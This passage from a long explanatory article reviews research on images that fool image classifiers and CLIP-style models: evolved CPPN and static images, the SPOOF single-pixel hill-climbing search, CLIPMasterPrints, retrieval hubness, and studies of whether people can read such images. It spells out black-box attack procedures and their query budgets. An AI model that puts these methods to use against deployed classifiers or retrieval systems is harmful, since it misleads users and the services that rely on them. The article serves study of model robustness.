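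The CPPNs in the study start without hidden nodes, so the first images are very simple. Mutation adds nodes over time, which encourages evolution to try simple, regular images before complicated ones. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) explain how regularity can survive as the network grows. If a new node takes its input from a node that already produces a symmetric pattern, its own pattern can be symmetric too.

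### What people drew with the same encoding

CPPNs can draw recognisable objects as well as abstract patterns. If they couldn't, unrecognisable results would be weak evidence about the classifier. Their range is clear from Picbreeder, a website where visitors saw 15 CPPN images and picked one or more as parents for the next 15. One of the best-known Picbreeder images is a skull. Another is a butterfly, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) shows what each node of its CPPN contributes. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used a record of 9,758 images that visitors published between 2008 and about 2016.

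Mutating some of these CPPNs also changes their pictures in surprisingly orderly ways. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the skull's network, the picture usually stayed a skull, and one weight changed the height of its mouth. They then used gradient descent to train a network with the same structure to draw an almost identical skull, but changing that network's weights produced meaningless distortions. So how easily a picture can evolve further depends on the network that draws it as well as on the encoding.

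Recognisable pictures are rare among the images a CPPN can draw, though. Kumar and colleagues describe the vast majority as uninterpretable blobs. According to Earle and colleagues, evolution that selects only for similarity to a target picture fails even when the target is a known Picbreeder image, and searches that also reward diversity do better. One line of descent on Picbreeder went from a face to an eye to a frog to a car, and someone trying to breed a car would have had little reason to pick the face.

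This makes the 2015 experiments harder to interpret. The encoding could draw recognisable things, and AlexNet often gave Picbreeder images sensible labels, so a recognisable result was possible. But an unrecognisable result for "skunk" doesn't show that AlexNet would score a recognisable CPPN skunk any lower, because the search may never have come close to one.

The results also depend on who or what selects the images. Earle and colleagues replaced Picbreeder's human users with vision-language models, which accept both images and text, and had them choose images without a set target. People had tended to produce sharper, more refined pictures than the models did. Adding more agents with different personalities made the models' collection more varied, though nondescript, noisy and potentially adversarial images also spread through it.

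### Digits

Nguyen and colleagues ran evolution with both encodings on both networks:

| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | Direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (MNIST) | CPPN | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | Direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | CPPN | 5,000 | 88.11% |

With the direct encoding, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images for all ten digits that looked like static but that LeNet classified with 99.99% confidence. The mutation rate starts at 10%, so a mutation changes about 78 of the 784 pixels, and 200 generations are too few for the rate to halve. The whole experiment takes around five minutes on an ordinary four-core computer, according to *Fooling Code*, the notes that accompany the study's software.

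CPPNs needed only a few generations to reach the same confidence. Their images had strokes and other regular shapes, but people could not recognise them as digits. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* shows certain shapes recurring across 50 independent runs. Images for "1" tended to have vertical bars, and those for "2" a horizontal bar in the lower half. The patterns for "3" and "8" were often similar, perhaps because adding a mirror image to a 3 makes an 8.

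The repeated bars are better evidence about LeNet than any single image. CPPNs draw horizontal and vertical bars equally easily, so the encoding alone doesn't explain why the images for one digit have horizontal bars and those for another have vertical bars. The static images have no such pattern to compare by eye, even though LeNet's confidence in them is just as high.

### Photographs

LeNet may have made these mistakes because it was trained on too little data. A network can overfit a small dataset such as MNIST, learning quirks of the examples that don't hold more widely. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tested AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet, to see if a much larger dataset would prevent the problem.

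The larger dataset seemed to make fooling images much harder to find with the direct encoding. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence was 21.59%, below the 33.7% median for photographs that AlexNet misclassifies. Images of static still reached 99% confidence or more for 45 of the 1,000 classes.

The low median is not a reliable measure of how well AlexNet resists static. With 1,000 classes instead of ten, the top logit needs a bigger lead over the others to produce high confidence. The mutation schedule may also have nearly stopped the search while the images were still improving. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger budget, the median on AlexNet rose to 99.91%.

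The study's scoring method probably also made static harder to evolve. AlexNet took 227-by-227-pixel images, so Nguyen and colleagues cut ten versions out of each 256-by-256 image (the centre, the four corners, and mirror images of all five) and averaged the confidences. A pixel's position can shift by up to 29 pixels from one crop to another, and it moves to the opposite side in the mirrored versions. These changes should affect broad or repeating patterns less than finely tuned static. The study did not test how much this mattered.

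CPPNs did far better in a quarter of the generations. Their median confidence of 88.11% is close to the 86.7% that AlexNet gives to photographs it classifies correctly, and many images passed 99.99%. If the 999 other classes all had equal logits, the top class would need a logit lead of 8.9 to reach 88.11%, compared with 5.6 to reach the direct encoding's 21.59%. The gap between the encodings is therefore proportionally smaller in logits than in percentages, though still large. The search also took much more computation than on MNIST, about four days on 128 processor cores.

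Nguyen and colleagues selected images to show the range of patterns evolution produced, including grids, stripes, blobs and rings in many colours. The classifier's average confidence in these images was 99.12%. They took the variety as a sign that evolution was finding something specific to each class. The selection shows that very different patterns can get high scores, but because they picked the images for their diversity, it doesn't show how varied a typical set would be.

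### Dogs and cats

With the CPPN encoding, evolution had noticeably more trouble reaching high confidence in classes 157 to 286 on the ImageNet list, which are mostly breeds of dog and kinds of cat, than in other classes. Nguyen and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be right.

The first possible explanation is the amount of training data. ImageNet has many more classes of dogs and cats than of cars, for instance, so a network sees many dogs and cats in training and may use more of its units to tell them apart. It would then overfit these animals less and be harder to fool about them. If so, larger datasets should make networks harder to fool in general.

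The second explanation is that similar classes compete for confidence. A high confidence in "Japanese spaniel" requires a high logit for that breed and much lower ones for the Blenheim spaniel and every other similar dog. A pattern that suggests "dog" in general raises many logits together, and the softmax then divides the confidence among them. If an image raised all 130 classes in the band equally, none could get more than 1/130, or about 0.8%, even if the network gave no confidence to any class outside the band. On this account, having many similar classes protects a class, and a network with more classes would be harder to fool.

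One weakness of the data explanation is that a single dog breed has roughly 1,300 training photographs, no more than most other ImageNet classes. Any advantage from data would therefore have to come from photographs of other breeds. The MNIST results also count against the explanation, since MNIST has about 6,000 training images per class and LeNet was still easier to fool than AlexNet. This is only weak evidence, because the two networks and datasets differ in many other ways.

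Adding up an image's confidence across all the dog and cat classes would help to separate the two explanations. The total should be high if breeds are competing for confidence, even when no single breed scores well, and low if the network is hard to fool about dogs and cats in general. The study reports only the confidence in each target class, so it leaves the question open.

### Relatives and repeat runs

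Evolution produced similar images for some groups of related classes. In one run, the champions for three kinds of lizard looked much alike, and so did the champions for three breeds of small, fluffy dog. The classifier assigned high confidence to all of them, so dog classes tended to score low but did not always do so.

Part of the resemblance comes from MAP-Elites itself. When the offspring of one lizard champion scores higher for another lizard species than the current champion there, it replaces that champion and keeps most of its parent's pattern. Two similar champions may therefore be parent and descendant. Their resemblance shows that a pattern that works for one lizard can work for another with small changes, but not that it is the only pattern or the best one for lizards.

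Other runs produced different images for the same lizards and dogs, again with similar images within each group. Gradient ascent had also reached different images from different starting noise, but in evolution chance also affects every mutation and choice of parent, so one early success can influence the whole run. Each run finds some of the patterns that fool AlexNet, and five runs are far too few to find them all.

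### Removing the copies

Many CPPN images repeat the same element, such as the buttons in an image that AlexNet labels "remote control". The repetition might come from the encoding alone and add nothing to the score, since a single sine node can repeat a pattern across the whole picture.

To test whether the repetition raised AlexNet's confidence, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran the edited images through the network again. Confidence dropped for many images, usually by a small amount. The extra copies had been raising the score in those images, so the CPPN encoding did not fully explain the repetition. The gradient-ascent images from Simonyan and colleagues also had repeated parts, though they were not made with CPPNs.

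From this, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that networks like AlexNet tend to learn small and medium-sized features of objects more than their overall structure. A network that had learned what a whole fox looks like should become less confident when it sees many pairs of ears, since real photographs rarely contain them. The test supports this interpretation for the images they edited, but those were selected examples. Removing part of a picture by hand also changes its background and colour balance, and these changes might themselves lower the score.

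The small drops in confidence are also easy to misread, because confidence close to 1 barely changes even when the target's logit changes a lot. If the other logits stay the same, the target's logit has to fall by 4.6 to lower confidence from 99.99% to 99%, and by the same amount to lower it from 99% to 50%.

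## How do the searches compare in cost, reach and results?

When the network's weights are available, gradient ascent is usually the way to find a fooling image that takes the least computation. Without the weights, a search has to rely on the classifier's outputs alone. On ImageNet networks, such a search typically takes thousands or tens of thousands of queries for each class, but it can still reach nearly the same confidence.

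### What one evaluation provides

Suppose a classifier takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels and has 1,000 classes. The searches differ in how much they use from running one image through it:

| Search | Access needed | What the search uses from one evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Weights | 150,528 slopes, one for each pixel value |
| MAP-Elites | Confidence in every class | 1,000 comparisons, one with each champion |
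| Hill climbing on one class | Confidence in the target class | One comparison |

Calculating a gradient takes about as much computation as two or three ordinary queries, because the calculation has to go back through the network after the image has gone forwards. Measuring the slopes that make up the gradient one at a time would take about three times the 50,000 queries that SPOOF, a recent black-box search, uses in total for each class.

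Each step of hill climbing on one class shows only whether the confidence rose, which is at most one bit of information. Fifty thousand steps therefore provide at most a third of a bit per pixel value, far too little to specify one particular image. That can be enough to find a fooling image because a great many different images would work. MAP-Elites makes 1,000 comparisons per image, but most of them provide little information as the champions improve.

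All of these black-box searches need the classifier's confidence scores. If a service returned only its top label, a search for "starfish" could not detect a rise in confidence from 0.001 to 0.01, and would have nothing to guide it until "starfish" became the top label. Rounding to two decimal places causes a milder version of the problem, because it hides an early improvement from 0.001 to 0.002.

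### The 2015 searches with a larger budget

In 2015, CPPN images did far better than static on AlexNet. Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated both searches in December 2025, first with budgets that match the originals and then with many more queries. They used ready-trained ImageNet versions of AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and they added SPOOF, a search of their own. This table gives the mean confidence in the target over all 1,000 classes:

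| Search | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN | 2,000 | 76.74% | 50.44% | 69.10% |
| Direct | 8,000 | 37.83% | 35.02% | 93.49% |
| CPPN | 50,000 | 91.43% | 72.77% | 87.23% |
| Direct | 50,000 | 93.76% | 71.52% | 99.13% |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 75.42% | 79.53% | 99.41% |

The smaller budgets correspond to the 5,000 and 20,000 generations of the 2015 runs, if each generation tests 400 images and the 1,000 classes share the total. MAP-Elites considers every image for all the classes, so its "queries per class" is an average, and a full run at the largest budget takes 50 million queries. SPOOF searches for each class separately, so a search for only a starfish image takes at most 50,000 queries at that budget.

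On AlexNet, the larger budget closed the gap between the encodings. Median confidence reached 99.91% with the direct encoding, which produces static, and 99.15% with CPPNs. If the other 999 classes had equal logits, these medians would correspond to logit leads of 13.9 and 11.7, so static finished slightly ahead. AlexNet had looked resistant to static in 2015 mainly because the search stopped too early.

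The number of queries may not be the whole explanation, though. The 2015 mutation schedule nearly stops the search by generation 20,000, so running it for longer would achieve almost nothing. The longer search must have either tested more children in each generation or kept mutating them for longer, and in the second case the schedule is also part of the explanation.

Results on the other two networks suggest that neither encoding is better in general. With 50,000 queries, the two were almost level on ResNet-50, but static was well ahead on ViT-B/16, where even its 8,000-query search averaged 93.49%. If Nguyen and colleagues had been able to run their experiment on ViT-B/16, they might have concluded that static fools networks easily and that regular patterns are the harder case.

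ViT-B/16 was the easiest network to fool with static and SPOOF, while AlexNet was the easiest to fool with CPPNs. ResNet-50 had the lowest mean in every row except the SPOOF row. ViT-B/16 classifies photographs much more accurately than AlexNet does, so higher accuracy does not by itself make a network harder to fool.

The comparison covers three older public checkpoints, ResNet-50 (a 2015 design), AlexNet (2012) and ViT-B/16 (2020), which are too few to compare transformers with convolutional networks in general. A network that generally gives lower confidences will also look harder to fool at any fixed threshold. The comparison left out gradient ascent, so it does not measure how many fewer queries a search would need with access to the weights.

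### One pixel value at a time

SPOOF does without populations and genomes. For each target class, the search goes like this:

1. Start with a black image and record the classifier's confidence in the target.
2. Pick one channel of one pixel at random (its red, green or blue value) and change it.
3. Run the new image through the classifier.
4. Keep the change if the confidence rose, and undo it if not.
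5. Return to step 2 until the queries run out.

The result is a black image with scattered altered pixels. On average, SPOOF changed 2.31% of the pixels for AlexNet, 1.23% for ResNet-50 and 3.63% for ViT-B/16, while both evolutionary searches changed 100% of the pixels. The study's text gives an average below 3% for SPOOF, which doesn't match the ViT-B/16 figure in its table.

Most of SPOOF's attempts evidently fail. Fifty thousand random picks land on about 42,500 different channels, or 28% of the total. If half of the changes helped, as they would in the linear approximation used earlier for small mutations, about 14% of the channels would be altered by the end of a full run, but the actual shares are much smaller.

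Progress also slows. On ViT-B/16, the median confidence reached 95% after 13,700 queries and 99.6% after 50,000. If every class starts at a confidence of 0.001 and the other classes stay equal to one another, the first 13,700 queries raise the target's logit lead by about 9.9, and the remaining 36,300 add only 2.6.

SPOOF's mean score on AlexNet is 75.42%, but its median is 96.85%. Half of the classes score at least 96.85%, so the other half must average only 51% to 54%. Comparing the mean and median shows that SPOOF nearly always succeeds on some AlexNet classes and often gets stuck on others. On ViT-B/16, the mean and median are almost the same because the search works for nearly every class.

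Gupta, Adami and Dolson describe SPOOF's median confidence as comparable to or higher than that of the evolutionary searches. This is generous for AlexNet, where both evolutionary medians were above 99% and both means were at least 16 points higher than SPOOF's. On ResNet-50, SPOOF's mean was about 7 points above the higher of the two evolutionary means. They also call ResNet-50 strongly resistant to SPOOF from a black canvas, although its mean confidence in their table is higher than AlexNet's.

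SPOOF's clearest advantage is its simplicity. It has no archive to maintain and alters only one image, so it took considerably less computing time than the evolutionary searches in all but one setting. On MNIST, it reached 99.68% confidence on LeNet within 500 queries, about an eighth as many as evolution used, and changed 21.08% of the pixels. But evolution reached 99.99%. If the other nine classes have equal logits, that requires a logit lead of 11.4, compared with 7.9 for SPOOF's result, so SPOOF needed fewer queries partly because it stopped at a lower confidence.

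The starting canvas also matters. A white canvas delayed the search slightly, and a canvas of random pixels gave the worst results. The direct encoding does very well from random pixels, but its mutations can alter thousands of values at once, while SPOOF's 50,000 single changes leave most of a noisy canvas unchanged.

### Nearly blank images

An earlier search than SPOOF also fooled networks with almost empty pictures. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) tried changing only one to 125 pixels of a single-colour image. They used differential evolution, which holds several hundred candidates, each a short list of pixel positions and colours. It makes a new candidate by adding half the difference between two candidates to a third. The new candidate replaces an old one if the network's confidence in it is higher.

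Five pixels on a black background were enough to make VGG16, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, reach an average confidence of 99% in each of the ten classes. Each search used 500 candidates and 3,000 rounds, or about 1.5 million evaluations. Limiting the search to so few pixels increases the number of evaluations it needs.

The handicap was much worse on ImageNet. Five-pixel images almost always failed to fool ResNet-50 after 500 rounds of 500 candidates, and dog and cat classes tended to be especially hard to target, as they had been with CPPNs. Kumano and colleagues did produce one grey image with ten altered pixels that reached 91% confidence as a "centipede", but the search took 30,000 rounds of 1,000 candidates, or about 30 million evaluations.

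They also showed that a search can fail even when a fooling image exists. On a blue background, differential evolution left VGG16's confidence in "car" at 0%, even with 125 altered pixels. They then used a white-box method, which followed gradients and was free to alter more pixels, and found a mostly blue image whose internal representation matched that of a real car photograph. The earlier 0% was therefore a limitation of the search and didn't show that VGG16 was safe from blue images.

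Hill climbing on single values also works on newer models. In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta and colleagues call their version SPOOK. Besides CLIP, they tested DINOv3, a model that learned from images without captions, and BiomedCLIP, which matches medical images with text. For DINOv3, the target was a typical representation of an image class instead of a caption.

In retrieval tests on ImageNet, the nearly blank canvases matched their intended targets in first place 94.1% of the time with CLIP and 85.8% with DINOv3. With CLIP on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs, the figure was 87.6%. BiomedCLIP rated canvases with no recognisable anatomy as closer to radiology reports than the reports' own scans. The basic method therefore still works on models trained in quite different ways. However, these models give similarity scores rather than class confidences,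 so the results don't show whether a newer ImageNet classifier would be harder or easier to fool than ViT-B/16.

### One image for many captions

In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) ran a gradient search and an evolutionary search on the same objective. They wanted a single image that CLIP would match with many unrelated captions. They named such images CLIPMasterPrints, after artificial "master" fingerprints that match many people's real ones.

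CLIP turns an image *x* into one list of numbers, $g(x)$, and a caption *c* into another, $f(c)$. Each list is a vector, an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The cosine similarity measures how closely the two arrows point the same way:

$$s(x,c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\|g(x)\| \, \|f(c)\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. CLIP's embeddings of a photograph and a caption that fits it well have a similarity of only about 0.3.

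For a set of captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the search maximises the lowest of the similarities:

$$\text{maximise } \min_k \, s(x, c_k)$$

Scoring an image by its minimum similarity keeps the search from neglecting difficult captions. An image with similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 has a higher average than one with 0.3 for all three, but a lower minimum. At each step, the gradient search therefore improves the match with the caption that fits worst.

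The captions in the main test were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. The gradient search started from random pixels and took 1,000 steps. The evolutionary search worked on a list of 7,056 numbers, called a latent vector, because the 338,688 values in a 336-by-336 colour image were too many for its algorithm. A decoder, a network taken from the image generator Stable Diffusion, expanded each latent vector into a full image. Freiberger and colleagues did not use the generator's usual process of making a picture from a prompt.

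The decoder has the same role here as the CPPN in the 2015 experiments. Evolution changes a compact description, and a fixed procedure draws the image from it. The search chose latent vectors using CMA-ES, an evolutionary algorithm that draws each round of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution. After scoring the candidates with CLIP, it moves the distribution towards the better ones and stretches it along directions that have led to higher scores. The search ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each.

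| Image | Images evaluated in the search | Similarity to the painting captions |
|---|---|---|
| Each painting, with its own caption | None | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| Random noise | None | 0.12 to 0.18 |
| Gradient search | 1,000 | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Evolutionary search | About 558,000 | 0.32 to 0.38 |

The gradient search scored much higher than evolution with 1/558 as many images. Even if each gradient step counts as three queries, evolution used 186 times as many. Evolution's image still scored about as well as the real paintings or better on every caption. Although the image was meaningless, CLIP scored it slightly higher than the *Mona Lisa* and higher than *Guernica* on those paintings' own captions.

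Evolution did worse both because it lacks gradients and because the decoder limits which images it can produce, as Freiberger and colleagues mention. Running gradient ascent on the latent vector, by backpropagating through the decoder, would separate the two effects, but they did not include that test. They also made only one image per method for the paintings, so the size of the gap might vary from run to run.

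The gradient image resembles plain noise, while the evolved one has grainier patterns with more contrast. Yet CLIP gives the gradient image a similarity of only 0.24 to the caption "Random noise image", less than half its similarity to any of the paintings. Blurring any part of either image lowered its scores for the painting captions, so the match depends on the whole picture rather than on ten small regions that each suggest one painting. The evolved image was more robust to blurring.

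A third search started from an ordinary picture and changed each pixel value by at most 15 levels out of 255. Its result still looked like the original, with some visible artefacts, and scored 0.45 to 0.49. The search worked poorly with a limit of 10 levels or less.

Geometry helps explain how one image can match ten unrelated captions better than the right paintings do. The diagonal of a cube has a cosine of 0.58 with each of the three perpendicular edges it starts from. With *n* perpendicular captions, a vector that points equally towards all of them has a similarity of $1/\sqrt{n}$ to each. For ten captions, that is 0.32, already above the real paintings' average of 0.29. The limit is higher if the captions have even a little in common. If each pair has a similarity of 0.21, the best vector reaches 0.54 with all ten.

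The low scores of matching image-caption pairs are therefore part of the problem. CLIP tends to place images in one area of its space and captions in another, a separation known as the modality gap. An unnatural image can land nearer to the captions than any photograph does. To test this explanation, Freiberger and colleagues shifted the two groups partway towards each other without retraining the model. On a set of 25 ImageNet classes, the original gradient image had beaten 99.92% of the real photographs of those classes, but after the shift it beat only 3.2%. A new gradient search against the shifted model produced an image that beat 63.2%, so the gap explains much but not all of the weakness.

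Evolution came closer to the gradient search on those 25 classes than it had on the paintings. Its image scored higher than 97.92% of the photographs. With 50 validation photographs per class, one photograph out of 1,250 outscored the gradient image and 26 outscored the evolved image. However, this measure hides differences in similarity once an image outscores nearly every photograph. The evolutionary search also had a larger budget here, about 1.4 million images. Both results carried over to the 975 untargeted classes, where the gradient image outscored an average of 87.3% of the photographs and the evolved image 74.02%.

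Later work found similar images and sounds for other models. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) describes single inputs that are returned for many irrelevant searches. One artificial audio clip was the top result for more than half of the text queries in a test collection. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) reports a white-box search for one image that would match every query to a document collection. The image always ranked first with a version of CLIP. It never ranked first with ColPali or GME, two newer models that have a much smaller modality gap, though it sometimes reached the top five.

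### Was evolution overkill?

Goodfellow and colleagues considered the evolutionary search in the 2015 experiments overkill, except perhaps on ImageNet, because one gradient step from noise could fool a CIFAR-10 network. They also argued that the geometric patterns in the images came from the biases of the search and were not unique in causing false positives.

The ImageNet results support Goodfellow and colleagues' argument about cost more strongly than they expected. Iterated gradient ascent quickly reached 99.99% confidence on AlexNet, far above what evolved static reached in 20,000 generations, so someone with the model's weights didn't need evolution on ImageNet either. These results don't validate the one-step method, which Goodfellow and colleagues tested only on smaller problems.

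Without the weights, a search can't follow the gradient, so evolution has to be compared with other black-box searches. SPOOF, which uses no population and no CPPNs, suggests that much of the evolutionary machinery is optional. It had a higher mean than either evolutionary encoding on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, but evolution was clearly better on AlexNet with the same number of queries.

In 2015, one gradient step from noise would have produced a false positive with little computation, but it would have been a poor test of whether a search would produce the recognisable pictures that Nguyen and colleagues had hoped for.

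No particular pattern is necessary to fool a classifier, so the objection about patterns is right on that point. Regular CPPN images, scattered dots and static all reached median confidences above 96% on AlexNet, and the two CLIPMasterPrints searches made different-looking images for the same captions. Anyone who saw only the CPPN images might think AlexNet had a special weakness for stripes and grids.

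A pattern that comes from the search's bias can also raise the score, as the repeated elements in many CPPN images did. Regular patterns also helped evolution reach higher confidence with fewer queries on AlexNet. In the 2025 re-run, CPPN images averaged 76.74% after 2,000 queries per class, while static averaged 37.83% after 8,000. On ViT-B/16, static did better even with equal budgets, so how much a bias towards regular patterns helps depends on the network.

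## Are the images meaningless, or do they contain features of the class?

An evolved image that AlexNet labels "baseball" has red marks on a white background, much like a baseball's stitching. The "starfish" image has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "remote control" image has a grid of buttons. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the images contain some, but not all, of the real features of these classes. The search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the other 999, so red stitching can be enough for "baseball" even when the rest of the ball is missing.

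The images might instead depend on accidents of one network's weights. Two networks trained on the same photographs end up with different weights because training starts from random ones, so a search could be finding quirks that only one of them has. People who notice the stitching may be reading it into the picture because they already know the label.

If the images contain partial features of the class, a second network trained on the same photographs should often give them the same labels as the first, and people should be able to pick the right label from a list. If accidents explain the images, the second network should usually disagree, and people should guess no better than chance. The two tests could give different results, though, because photographs may contain patterns that reliably predict the class but that people never notice. Images built from such patterns would fool other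 networks and still look meaningless to us.

### Other networks

Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They evolved CPPN images on one network and ran them through the other, then did the same in the opposite direction. The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* gives these averages:

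| | ImageNet pair | MNIST pair |
|---|---|---|
| Images from each network | 1,000 | 300 |
| Same top label on both networks | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Same top label, with at least 99% confidence on both | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Share of same-label images that scored higher on the original network | 96.6% | 92.2% |

Random guessing would match the label 0.1% of the time on ImageNet and 10% on MNIST. Even if the second ImageNet network has a few default labels for strange pictures, they can't explain much of the 64.4%, because MAP-Elites makes one image for each class. A network that put every strange picture into the same 20 classes would match only about 20 of the 1,000.

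High confidence transferred much less often than the label did. The 6.1% figure overstates the loss, because many of the images probably hadn't reached 99% confidence on the original network either (the median in the main ImageNet experiment was 88.11%). On MNIST, where evolution easily reaches 99.99%, more than half of the images that kept their label also kept a confidence of at least 99%. Some loss is likely even if the features are real, because the search kept each image for scoring unusually well on one particular network, and part of that score will be luck.

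Networks with different designs agreed less. GoogLeNet is a deeper convolutional network than AlexNet, trained on the same photographs. AlexNet gave the same top label to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet did so for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet. Both figures are far above chance, which is consistent with the partial-feature account, but that account doesn't easily explain the drop from the 64.4% agreement between identical networks. Baseball stitching is the same whichever network processes it, so much of what the identical networks shared must have come from their common design and not simply from what baseballs look like.

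The researchers also evolved images against AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a slight variation on AlexNet) at once, scoring each image by the average of the three networks' confidences. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 90%, and the median over all classes was 65.2%. An average of 90% requires at least 70% from every network, so those 231 images fooled all three. The median is weaker evidence that images fooled all three, because two networks at 97.8%, such as the similar AlexNet and CaffeNet, and a third at zero would also average 65.2%.

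The ensemble test shows that some patterns are common to several networks and that evolutionary search can find them when the score rewards them. The score in a single-network search doesn't favor shared patterns, so the search returns a mixture of these and patterns specific to that network.

### Can people guess the label?

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how AlexNet had classified 48 of the CPPN images that fooled it. They described the classifier to participants as a machine that looks at pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. About 200 people took part online in each version of the experiment.

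In the simplest version, participants chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other 47 images, and they picked AlexNet's 74% of the time. That might only mean that "bagel" suits a golden blob better than "pinwheel" does, so another group chose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". Two further groups chose from all 48 labels. One tried to guess the machine's answer, while the other heard nothing about a machine and answered the question "What is this?"

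The last version used eight of the evolved static images. Participants saw all eight together, along with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static image that matched best.

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who beat chance, and it was high every time. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and calculated how often the average participant agreed with the network:

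| Task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| AlexNet's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight static images, one label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |

The two measures give very different impressions of the 48-label tasks. A participant who matched AlexNet on two of the 48 images counted as above chance, and so did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues point out that 45% of blindfolded participants would "agree" with the network by that count. None of the 335 real participants in those two tasks matched it on half or more of the images.

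Still, 10% is nearly five times the chance rate. When the researchers ranked the 48 labels by how many people chose them, AlexNet's label also came ninth or tenth on average, while random answers would put it around the middle. So people do get some information from these images, but there is disagreement about what that information is.

Dujmović and colleagues think the features are mostly colour and simple shape. A few images, such as the chain-link fence, plainly show their class. Others have a feature that fits their class but also many others, so people can rule out some answers and guess among the rest. On 21 of the 48 images, people chose the classifier's label no more often than expected by chance.

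To test this, the researchers showed people ten of the images, with four possible labels for each. One group saw AlexNet's label and three random ones. The other saw AlexNet's label and three chosen because the objects they name share a visible feature with the image. For an orange curve that AlexNet classifies as a volcano, the three chosen labels were lighter, missile and table lamp.

Agreement was 49.8% with the random labels but only 28.5% with the similar ones, compared with 25% by chance. AlexNet had the similar labels among its 1,000 options and was still more than 99% confident in the label it chose.

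This is good evidence that the images don't specify one class for people, but the comparison is somewhat lopsided. Evolutionary search selected each image because AlexNet scored the target class above every alternative, and the researchers then chose alternatives that would look attractive to a person. A partial feature can also belong to more than one class. An orange curve is part of what a volcano looks like, and part of what a lighter looks like too. The partial-feature account doesn't explain why AlexNet assigns such high confidence to the volcano.

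The results depend as much on which images are used as on which labels are offered. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five images for each class in separate runs, and Dujmović and colleagues first asked people which of the five looked most and least like the class. New participants then scored well above chance on the best images and below chance on the worst, even when the alternative labels were random. Some of that gap was expected, because people had already sorted the images by resemblance. But AlexNet was equally confident in both sets, so the features that raise its confidence in "penguin" need not make an image look more like a penguin.

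People did worst on images made for other networks or by other searches. They averaged 26% accuracy on the ImageNet images, where guessing among the ten labels would give 10%. They were barely above chance on CPPN images that LeNet labels as digits, and at chance on the static images made for LeNet. The vertical bars that recurred in LeNet's "1" images therefore help people recognize the digit only slightly.

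Dujmović and colleagues also made their own images of static by gradient ascent on AlexNet and ResNet-18, starting from random pixels. Participants saw three of these images and tried to pick the one that matched a label. They performed at chance overall, and they did not match any individual image to its label significantly more often than chance.

That last result seems to contradict the earlier one, in which people matched evolved static to its labels at more than twice the chance rate. Different search methods may explain this. The 2015 study averaged confidence over ten crops, which favours patterns large enough to still work when shifted. Zhou and Firestone noticed that many of the static images have a small object-like patch near the centre, which would stay inside every crop. Ordinary gradient ascent on a single view does not favour such patterns. The eight static images were also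 a tiny and unusual sample, since evolved static rarely reached 99% confidence.

### Images that fool many networks but not people

Under Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture, people should tend to find that an attack's images resemble their target classes if the attack makes visible patterns, the images are robust and transfer between systems, and the systems recognise ordinary images about as well as people do. If this is right, truly meaningless images would come mainly from quirks of individual networks, and testing on several networks would filter them out.

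Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 fooling images to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. The ten included AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and VGG-16. People chose the networks' label well above chance when the three alternative labels were random, but slightly below chance when the alternatives shared visible features with the image. The results were almost the same for images selected on AlexNet alone.

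Agreement among networks did not make the images easier for people to read. The conjecture holds if an image only has to resemble its class more than a random object does, but not if it has to look more like a volcano than like a lighter. The participants also agreed with one another more than with the networks, which suggests that they were responding to something definite in the pictures other than what the networks responded to.

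The two groups agree more on the main point than their titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants recognised most of the images spontaneously. They compare the images to a cloud that looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A person can make that distinction, but a classifier has to choose a label either way. The comparison seems the fairest summary of the CPPN images, but it fits the gradient-made static poorly because people found no resemblance there at all.

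In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that small adversarial changes to photographs can influence what people perceive. Because those images are adversarial examples, they provide little evidence about whether people can recognize the class in a fooling image. But they give some reason to doubt that people are blind to every pattern that looks like noise.

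### A twentieth of the pixels

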